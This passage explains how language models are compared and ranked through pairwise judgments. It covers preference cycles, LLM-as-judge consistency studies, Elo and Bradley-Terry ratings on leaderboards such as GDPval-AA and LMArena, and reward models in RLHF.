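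Cycles can come from random error, from a judge who weighs different qualities in different pairs, from judges who disagree about priorities, or from differences between tasks. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind removes only the cycles that come from random error.

### Random error

A judge who tosses a fair coin for each of three comparisons can return eight sets of verdicts. Two are cycles, so this judge produces a cycle in 25% of triples. More accurate judges produce fewer cycles. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. A judge who gets each of those pairs right 60% of the time, and the easier pair of A and C right 69% of the time, produces a cycle in 22% of triples. With rates of 90% and 99%, the cycle rate is about 2%. Random error therefore causes the most cycles when the competitors are close in quality. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict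 gradually removes these cycles.

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith used cycles to measure how consistent a judge is. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, sets out their method. If a judge compares every pair of *n* items once, without ties, then

*cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all items*

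where *w* is the number of comparisons an item wins. The first term counts all the triples. The sum counts the consistent ones, because each of those contains exactly one item that beats the other two. If five models win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, there are 10 − 8 = 2 cycles. Five items allow at most five cycles, so the judge's coefficient of consistency is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A judge who produces no cycles scores 1.

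But a judge can score 1 and still be useless. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that picks a random ranking on each run, and answers every question from it, never produces a cycle. The paper had three small language models decide which homeless households should get housing first and which emergency patients needed care most urgently. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen produced the most on three of them, yet its rankings changed the least between runs on all four.

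Pokharel and colleagues also calculated that, in a simple model of random error, cycles become rarer as the number of cases grows. But in their data the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same. This is weak evidence against random error, because they varied the number of cases by drawing random samples from one set of comparisons. Such samples contain the same share of cycles on average, whatever causes the cycles.

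### One judge with several criteria

A judge who makes no mistakes can still produce a cycle by choosing whichever output wins on more qualities. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers to an open-ended question.

| | Rigor | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | best | middle | worst |
| Answer B | middle | worst | best |
| Answer C | worst | best | middle |

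Suppose the judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of the three qualities. A beats B on rigor and vividness, B beats C on rigor and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness.

A judge who gave each quality a fixed weight and added up the points could not produce this cycle, because each answer would have a single total. The cycle requires a judge who counts the qualities on which each answer is better, or one whose weights change from pair to pair. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the inconsistency in model judges to changing standards. When the judges wrote their own rubric for a question before comparing answers, the number of changes needed to turn their verdicts into a consistent ranking fell by 11%. The gain was modest, perhaps because a rubric can list qualities without fixing their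 weights.

Benchmark scores can form cycles in the same way. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, so one model beats another if it does better on at least two of three measures. It found widespread cycles, but it searched every set of three measures and counted a subject as cyclic if any set produced even one cycle, so a high count was likely.

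### Several judges with different priorities

Cycles can also arise when every judge is consistent. Suppose three lawyers rank three memos. The first cares most about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares most about brevity and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares most about tone and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

This is Condorcet's paradox, formalized in the eighteenth century. Hiring thirty more lawyers, split evenly among the same three sets of priorities, would not change the result. A shared rubric could, but only if it specified in advance whether accuracy, brevity or tone matters most.

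A single language model may behave like a panel of this kind. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, repeating each comparison many times. They tested whether one ranking plus random error could explain the choices. If it could, and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as either of those. Nearly every model broke this rule by more than chance would allow. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete.

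A statistical model that mixed several consistent rankings often predicted language models' choices better than one ranking did. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models absorb the conflicting values of the many people whose writing and feedback they learn from. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's choices took the equivalent of about 2.4 rankings for moral dilemmas and 4.9 for city populations. Conflicting values may explain the first result, but city populations have one correct order, so the extra rankings for factual questions like these probably reflect different rules of thumb or gaps in knowledge. But one ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices for both kinds of question.

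### Differences between tasks

The last cause doesn't require any inconsistency or disagreement among judges. In an invented example, a newer model, an older model and a human professional each produce work of varying quality. On each task, every competitor's score is equally likely to be any of three values, independently of the others:

- Newer model: 2, 4 or 9
- Older model: 1, 6 or 8
- Professional: 3, 5 or 7

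A, B and C each average 5. The judge sees the true scores and always picks the higher one. Each pair of competitors has nine equally likely combinations of scores.

| Comparison | Combinations the named winner wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model beats older model | 2–1, 4–1, 9–1, 9–6, 9–8 | 5/9 (56%) |
| Older model beats professional | 6–3, 6–5, 8–3, 8–5, 8–7 | 5/9 (56%) |
| Professional beats newer model | 3–2, 5–2, 5–4, 7–2, 7–4 | 5/9 (56%) |

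The win rates form a cycle even though every output has a true score and the judge never errs. On any single task, the three outputs have a clear order. The cycle appears only when the evaluators add up the verdicts across tasks, as in Condorcet's paradox, with tasks in place of voters. Testing on ten thousand tasks would only measure the cycle more precisely.

Average scores can't form a cycle, because each competitor has only one. But as with the ten memos, a competitor can win most of its comparisons and still have the lower average. Pass rates can't form a cycle either, but the leader depends on the pass mark. The professional leads at a pass mark of 3, the older model at 6 and the newer model at 9.

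The example depends on the competitors having different patterns of strengths. The newer model is usually mediocre but occasionally brilliant, the older model is usually good but occasionally terrible, and the professional is steady. If all three had independent scores that followed normal distributions, the one with the higher average in each pair would win more than half of their comparisons, so no cycle could form. Models and people seem to fail in different ways, so it is worth checking for cycles when win rates are close to 50%.

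### How often model judges produce cycles

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by their win rate against a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, with a language model as the judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues examined whether the ranking depends on the choice of baseline. They used 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's tasks, with GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer.

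They measured intransitivity in two ways. The first is the percentage of tasks on which the verdicts about three models are inconsistent. They treated a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so this percentage includes cases where A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. The second is the size of the inconsistency. For each pair, they used the Bradley–Terry model to predict the judge's preference from the other two pairs, then calculated how far the actual preference was from the prediction. If a judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, a 49% preference for A over C is a smaller violation than a 0% preference.

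Xu and colleagues chose four sets of three models with different gaps in ability. They also repeated the count without treating near-even preferences as ties, which leaves essentially only full cycles.

| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo: all inconsistencies | GPT-4-Turbo: cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo: all inconsistencies | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far above B, B far above C | 4.0% | 0.3% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
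| A far above B, B close to C | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.3% |
| A close to B, B far above C | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, inconsistency was most common when all three models were close, as one would expect from random error. The measure of the inconsistency's size also rose, from 0.112 for the widely separated models to 0.143 for the close ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, it stayed around 0.26.

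The headline rates of 4.0% to 8.5% and 21% to 23% mostly reflect near-ties rather than cycles. Position bias, the effect of answer order on the judgment, affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on over 96% of tasks. Averaging the two orders then left many of its preferences near 50%.

Xu and colleagues attribute the inconsistencies partly to position bias and partly to the judge's own reasoning. The evidence that reasoning contributes is weak. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on 68 tasks when judging the three close models, and on 67 of these at least one preference flipped when the answers swapped positions. This doesn't prove that position bias caused the inconsistencies, since judges also flip more easily when two answers are about equally good.

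Changing the prompt either made little difference or made the judge less consistent. Adding a checklist of questions about the answers reduced the number of inconsistent tasks from 68 to 64. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before choosing increased the number to 153, although it made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when they added up the verdicts over all tasks. One cycle appeared when they used a single verdict per task with the answers in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging over both orders and repeated calls therefore seems enough to prevent cycles between whole models, at least in this group.

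The rankings still changed when Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% had the same position in any two. Requiring the exact same position is a strict test, since moving one model up three places shifts three others. But the results show that win rates against a single baseline can give an unreliable order even without cycles between models.

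### Results with newer judges

Studies of judges newer than GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo still find cycles, at rates that vary widely with the task and method. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. It used the majority verdict from three identical prompts instead of averaging over both answer orders, which may be why these rates are higher than GPT-4-Turbo's. The paper doesn't give the number of triples, so the margins of error are unknown.

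Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models judge the coherence of eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. This is partly because eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a 0.8% rate spread evenly across documents would produce a cycle in roughly a third of them, which is what Gupta and Kumar found for Llama-3.1-70B. Mistral-Small's cycles, however, were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst one, 30% of triples were cyclic, more than coin tosses would produce on average.

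Feng and colleagues tested stronger judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, on 650 questions with six answers each. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, those in which all six answers came from the same model. That figure probably counts verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, not cycles. People were no more reliable. On complex tasks, they gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs when the order changed. Replacing model judges with people would therefore not guarantee a consistent ranking.

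The choice of baseline also matters. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the baseline. They checked the resulting rankings against one based on all 231 pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, about 5 pairs were in the wrong order when the baseline was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B, and about 21 were when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the group.

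Most of that difference probably doesn't come from cycles. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. A ranking that changes with the baseline therefore doesn't prove intransitivity, and this applies to Xu and colleagues' rankings too. In *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in the Lao language, by contrast, switching baselines changed the win rates but left the ranking largely the same.

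### Beating a model that beats the human

Even if a newer model beats an older one, and the older one beats a human professional, the newer model may not beat the professional, as the example with three scores shows.

High enough win rates do make the conclusion safe. Suppose the newer model beats the older one on 70% of tasks, and the older one beats the professional on 70%. Both must happen on at least 40% of tasks, and there the newer model also beats the professional. On the other 60%, the professional could win every time. The guarantee is

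*newer model's win rate against the professional ≥ (newer against older) + (older against professional) − 100%*

A is guaranteed to beat C more than 50% of the time only if A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C add up to more than 150%. This guarantee also requires that the comparisons use the same tasks and outputs, and that the judge is consistent within each task.

The Bradley–Terry model would instead predict a win rate of about 84%. Such predictions can be close among chatbots. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the other two win rates implied that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, and it actually won 72%. But a professional's work probably differs more from a model's than one chatbot's answers differ from another's, so the error could be larger.

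This problem arises with GDPval. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals, but OpenAI's latest announcements give no such figure for its successors. If a successor beat GPT-5.5 on 60% of the same tasks, its win rate against the professionals could be as low as 45%. The actual rate would very likely be much higher, but only a direct comparison could establish it.

Professionals may also become a poor baseline for ranking models. If the best models beat the professional on most tasks, those tasks no longer help rank them, just as most prompts in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study gave no information when o3 was the baseline. The human baseline is still the right one for testing whether models do better work than people.

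### What tournaments can fix

Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other. They combine the results into one strength score per model. To check the ranking, they compare it with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two models.

Correcting for answer length raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 81.4% to 95.0%. The tournament then raised it only slightly, to 96.4%. Kendall's correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3% with the tournament, which means that four more of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order as in Chatbot Arena.

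A round-robin needs 19 matches to place each new model on a leaderboard of 20. To reduce that number, Xu and colleagues also tried a design based on the Swiss tournaments used in chess. The new model first meets a random opponent, which gives a rough estimate of its strength. It then repeatedly meets the model closest to it in estimated strength, and the estimate is updated after each match. Five matches are enough for a leaderboard of 20, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round-robin's did.

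Costs rise faster when people do the grading. Comparing each of ten models with professionals once per task on GDPval's 220 public tasks takes 2,200 comparisons, while a round-robin among the models and professionals takes 12,100. Each comparison takes a grader about an hour.

Some researchers try to make the judges more consistent instead. Yu and colleagues removed the verdicts that caused cycles from a judge's training data. They measured the share of answers in a cyclic group, counting ties as links. This measure gives much higher figures than counting triples, and it was 68% for Qwen2.5-Max. Training a smaller judge on the cleaned data reduced its share from 64% to 51% but raised its agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points. Gupta and Kumar similarly found that reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles didn't reliably bring a ranking closer to people's. An evaluator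 can remove contradictions without knowing which verdicts were wrong.

Using several judges can help too. Panels of models improved consistency by up to 15% in Feng and colleagues' tests, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability when combining their verdicts. But judges with different priorities can still produce Condorcet's paradox, and a bias they all share will affect every match in a tournament.

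No tournament can remove a cycle that comes from real differences between tasks. In the example with the two models and the professional, each competitor wins 56% of its comparisons with one rival and 44% with the other, so all three tie in a round-robin. Adding a copy of the older model raises the newer model's average win rate to 52% and lowers the professional's to 48%. The newer model then ranks above the professional, although it still loses to the professional on 56% of tasks.

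## How win rates are turned into Elo ratings

A round-robin among 20 models produces 190 win rates, one for each pair. Leaderboards reduce these to one rating per model, usually on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. An Elo rating is based only on the results of comparisons and the assumptions needed to combine them, although it looks like an absolute score.

### From a win rate to points

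The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths:

*P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))*

The Elo scale uses powers of ten instead, and sets the units so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one:

*P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))*

The two formulas give the same predictions if one unit of θ equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. To get from a win rate *p* to a rating gap, the second formula is turned around:

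*Rᵢ − Rⱼ = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))*

A model that wins 70% of its comparisons against an opponent has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. The Elo difference is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. That logarithm is 0.368, so the model leads by about 147 points.

| Win rate, ties split equally | Odds | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 70 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 147 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 191 |
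| 90% | 9 to 1 | 382 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 512 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 798 |

Small changes in a win rate near 100% produce large changes in the rating. Going from 50% to 55% adds 35 points, while going from 95% to 99% adds 287.

Adding 500 points to every rating changes none of the predicted win rates, so evaluators have to choose a reference point for the scale. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Chatbot Arena fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and rated the others relative to it.

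Changing the starting point of an Elo scale can make a model seem to get worse. In early June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gave Claude Opus 4.8 a rating of 1890. Two weeks later, after the firm had revised the test and moved the scale, the model's rating was 1638. Its lead over GPT-5.5 fell only from 121 points to 107, and both leads imply that it would win about two in three comparisons against GPT-5.5. A rating, like a win rate, can therefore be interpreted only when the opponent, task set and judge are specified.

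### Fitting all the ratings together

With more than two competitors, the win rates rarely fit a single set of ratings exactly. Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 70 of 100, and A beats C in 80 of 100. The first two results imply that A is 294 points above C, but the third implies that A is only 241 points above C.

Analysts find a compromise by maximum likelihood. Any set of ratings implies a probability for each of the judges' verdicts, and analysts choose the ratings that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. With these ratings, each competitor's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. In the example, the best fit puts A 131 points above B and B 131 points above C. A's predicted wins are 68 against B and 82 against C, which add up to the 150 that A actually won.

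The basic model does not account for ties. Chatbot Arena and Artificial Analysis count each tie as half a win for both sides. The other common choice is to drop ties, which widens the rating gaps. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 40% and loses 20% leads by 70 points if ties count as half-wins and by 120 if they are dropped.

Chess federations don't refit everything after each game. They adjust the two players' ratings by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was:

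*new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)*

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales each change in rating. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with a K of 32 to track a model during training.

Ratings from sequential updates depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins ten of their twenty matches. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, B finishes about 130 points ahead, which implies that B should win 68% of the time. If B wins the first ten instead, A finishes about 130 points ahead. A joint fit gives them equal ratings in both cases.

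Giving recent games more weight makes sense for a chess player, who may have improved since last year, or for a model in training. A released model with fixed parameters doesn't improve between votes, so the order of its matches carries no information about its ability. *Ranking Unraveled*, a study of ranking methods for language models, lists inconsistent rankings among the problems with Elo updates. Chatbot Arena and Artificial Analysis both call their numbers Elo scores, but they calculate them by fitting all the models' ratings together.

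### What one rating per model assumes

Because the fit gives each model a single strength, it cannot represent cycles in the win rates, where A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It also hides differences between kinds of task, so the rating gap between two models depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose A wins 70% of coding comparisons against B and 40% of writing comparisons. A leads by 35 Elo points if half the tasks are coding and the rest are writing, but trails by 28 if only a fifth are coding.

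The usual fit also treats comparisons as independent, although comparisons that share a task are not. Artificial Analysis calculates its confidence intervals with a sandwich estimator, which remains valid despite some errors in the model. It would account for shared tasks only if the firm grouped the comparisons by task.

Finally, the competitors must be linked by comparisons. If two groups of models are never compared, directly or through a third model, an analyst could raise every rating in one group by 500 points and fit the results equally well. Comparisons between the groups are also insufficient if one group wins all of them, because the data then put no upper limit on the gap between the groups' ratings.

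### A human in the pool

Ratings among models show only which model is ahead. If human work enters the pool as another competitor, a model with the same rating as the human entry has reached parity with that work. This reference point stays fixed as new models arrive.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced such an anchor in June 2026 by setting human performance at 1000 in version 2 of GDPval-AA. Claude Fable 5 led with 1818, followed by Opus 4.8 with 1638 and GPT-5.5 with 1531. By the Elo formula, these models should beat the human entry 99.1%, 97.5% and 95.5% of the time, respectively.

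GPT-5.5's 531-point lead on GDPval-AA is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own GDPval result, in which the model won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals. Even if every tie counted as a win, that rate would imply a lead of only 300 points. GDPval-AA uses model judges and its own software for running the models, and either could favor the models. The Bradley–Terry assumptions may also fail over so large a gap. The 531-point lead therefore doesn't show that professionals would prefer GPT-5.5's work 95% of the time.

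A human anchor also becomes imprecise when models nearly always win. For *n* independent comparisons with a win rate of *p*, the 95% margin of error on the Elo gap is roughly 1.96 × 174 / √(n × p × (1 − p)). The table applies this formula to one comparison on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks.

| Model's true win rate | Human wins expected in 220 | Elo lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 | 0 | ±46 |
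| 75% | 55 | 191 | ±53 |
| 95% | 11 | 512 | ±105 |
| 99% | 2 | 798 | about ±230 |

In the last row, the rating depends on a couple of verdicts. The model leads by 815 points if the human work wins twice and by 936 if it wins once. If the human work never wins, the formula gives no finite value. Judges' mistakes also matter more here. If judges pick the wrong side 3% of the time, a model whose work is always better will win only 97% of comparisons and lead by about 604 points, so the measured gap mostly reflects the judges' error rate.

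Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty in large rating gaps by keeping weaker models in the pool. Suppose a model leads the human entry by 800 points, and another model is rated halfway between them. Splitting 220 comparisons evenly between the two 400-point gaps gives a margin of error of about ±160 points for the full gap, compared with ±232 if all 220 pit the top model directly against the human entry. However, this method assumes that the two smaller gaps add up to the gap that direct comparison would show.

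In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the human anchor with a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and fixed its rating at 1600. New models can lose to this opponent fairly often, so the evaluators can measure the rating gap between them more precisely. However, readers can no longer take 1000 as the human level.

### GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase

In GDPval-AA 2.1, the current version, each model works on the 220 public GDPval tasks in a sandbox with web search and has up to 250 turns per task. Artificial Analysis uses Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash as judges instead of OpenAI's professional graders, and one of the three compares each pair of unlabelled submissions. In early matches, each model faces many different opponents. Later matches mostly pair models with similar ratings, as in a Swiss tournament.

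Version 2.1 also allows for judges' errors, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model called Crowd-BT. In its usual form, the chance that a judge prefers A is

*η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)*

where *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is better and η is the chance that the judge reports the better one. If η is 90%, a model that is truly better 95% of the time wins only 86% of its comparisons. An ordinary fit would give it a lead of 315 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the full 512. The correction is only as good as the estimate of η, which Artificial Analysis bases on past judgments.

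In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of about 26 points. The 10-point gap between first and third is smaller than that margin and corresponds to winning 51.4% of comparisons, so the scores barely separate the three models.

AA-Briefcase, from the same firm, bases its rating partly on absolute grades. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks set in four simulated business projects, with nearly 2,000 source files of emails, Slack messages and spreadsheets. Model judges mark each submission against a rubric of pass-or-fail checks and compare it with another model's submission, separately on quality of analysis and on presentation.

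To combine the three, Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into synthetic matches. A fixed rule, rather than a judge, picks the winner of each match from these results, presumably favoring the model that passed more checks. The anchor for the combined rating is GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, fixed at 1000.

Converting win rates into Elo ratings discards the most useful feature of a rubric, which is that it measures how much of a task a model got right. At launch, Claude Fable 5 had the highest AA-Briefcase rating and the highest rubric pass rate, yet it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. The Elo rating shows neither result, but Artificial Analysis also publishes the pass rates.

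The firm then uses the rating in its Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks, by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A model rated 1500 would beat GPT-5.5 (medium) about 95% of the time, but its rating becomes 50%, so that percentage is not equivalent to half marks on a test.

### LMArena and the correction for style

LMArena, now called Arena, runs the leaderboard that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The competitors are all models, so the leaderboard has no human rating to compare them with.

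Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the top ratings in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that visitors would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. DeepSeek's model, 79 points behind the leader, would win about 39% of comparisons with Anthropic's.

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. LMArena's style correction adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry fit:

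*log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + β × (difference in style)*

The style measures include length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, each with its own β. The fit can separate style from strength because the difference in length between a model's answers and its opponent's varies. If a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the β for length rises and the model gets less credit for those wins.

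Suppose A wins 65% of its comparisons with B, a lead of 108 Elo points, and the fit attributes 40 of those points to A's longer answers. A's corrected lead is 68 points, so it would win about 60% of the time if both models wrote answers of equal length.

This correction helps when a developer has padded its model's answers, but it can remove credit for real quality. If A's answers are longer because they cover a case that B's leave out, some of the credit for completeness goes to β. The correction also doesn't adjust for an assertive or flattering tone unless someone measures that too. The corrected rating is still a better basis for comparing knowledge or reasoning, and Xu and colleagues used a style-controlled version as their reference for human preferences.

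### Private testing on LMArena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of LMArena. It covers 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues' main criticism is that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. In the researchers' simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised a rating by about 100 points. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes come in.

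Arena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good and their ratings differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical versions would be rated about 14 points too high. Luck alone would add 100 points to the best of ten only if each version had fewer than 30 votes.

But the versions may really differ in how much visitors like them, and fresh votes won't remove the preferred version's advantage. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is fair if the chosen version is better in general and is the one the public gets, but Singh and colleagues dispute both points. They argue that developers end up fitting their models to Arena's voters, and that nothing guarantees that the public gets the version on the leaderboard.

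Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1054. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 15-point gap is about what chance would produce. But a company that is allowed to publish only the higher of two such scores gains about 7 points on average without improving its model.

The two sides also disagree about how much data each group of model developers receives. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Much of the gap comes from how "open" is defined, since Singh and colleagues count 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, or 38.6% together. More seriously, they found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better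 experience. Unequal exposure doesn't bias a Bradley–Terry fit by itself, but it makes the ratings of rarely shown models less precise and gives the favored companies more examples of what voters ask.

The benefit of those examples is less certain. Singh and colleagues trained a model with different amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 Elo points against the baseline. However, as Arena points out, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would respond.

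Removing models can weaken the links between models that the ratings depend on. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had been silently removed, while only 47 were officially listed as removed. A retired model keeps a rating based on old requests and opponents, but the ratings are fitted as if it had faced the new ones too. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private score and to limit companies to about three versions at a time. Arena has promised only that if a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will label the winner's score provisional until the winner has 2,000 new votes. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it if the old votes still count. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would shrink an 11-point bias to about 7. Companies could also still pick the version that best suits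 Arena's voters, and only publishing all the scores would reveal this.

### How two votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the order of the top-ranked models. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. In a set of Chatbot Arena data, deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, put a different model first.

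Both votes were losses to weak models. In a Bradley–Terry fit, surprising results affect the ratings more than expected ones. If a model has a 95% chance of beating an opponent, a win exceeds the expected result by 0.05 and a loss falls short by 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins. A visitor's mistaken click can therefore distort the ratings more in a mismatch than in a close contest.

Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes to delete, and deleting two at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which a careful reader should already be able to see from the confidence intervals. But announcements of a new number one rarely include the intervals.

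Rankings from MT-Bench, a smaller test, were notably more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it uses expert graders and carefully written prompts. They found no consistent difference in robustness between human and model judges, so replacing LMArena's visitors with a language model would not by itself make the top rank more secure.

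## Comparisons and rubrics as training signals

Developers use comparisons and rubrics both to train models and to test them. This affects capability evaluation because the graders scoring a model may be similar to those whose judgments it was trained on.

The best-known way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs gets a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. This takes more outputs than people can judge, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for asking people to compare outputs instead of scoring them: comparing is often easier and more reliable.

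### From choices to rewards

At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They began with a model that imitated the summaries people had written of their own posts. Labelers then read a post with two summaries and chose the better one, and the team collected about 65,000 of these choices. The reward model learned to give each summary *y* of a post *x* a score *r(x, y)* by minimizing the average of

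*loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))*

where *y₁* is the summary the labeler preferred and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability that *y₁* wins, so the loss is small when the preferred summary gets a much higher score. Finally, the team trained the language model to maximize

*r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))*

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained writes the summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original imitating model writes it. The second term penalizes the trained model, with strength β, for drifting from the kind of text the reward model learned from.

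### The missing zero point

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same post. As with Elo ratings, adding a constant *c(x)* to every score for that post therefore changes nothing:

*(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)*

The loss is 0.31 whether the preferred and rejected summaries score 2 and 1 or −5 and −6. People's choices fit both pairs of scores equally well, so comparisons alone can't show whether the preferred answer is good or only less bad than the other.

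After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the human summaries averaged 0. They shifted every score by the same constant, but the loss doesn't change even if each post's scores are shifted by a different constant. A summary that scores 1 is therefore not necessarily better than a summary of a different post that scores 0. One network scores all the posts, so scores can probably be compared across similar posts, but the labelers' choices don't guarantee this.

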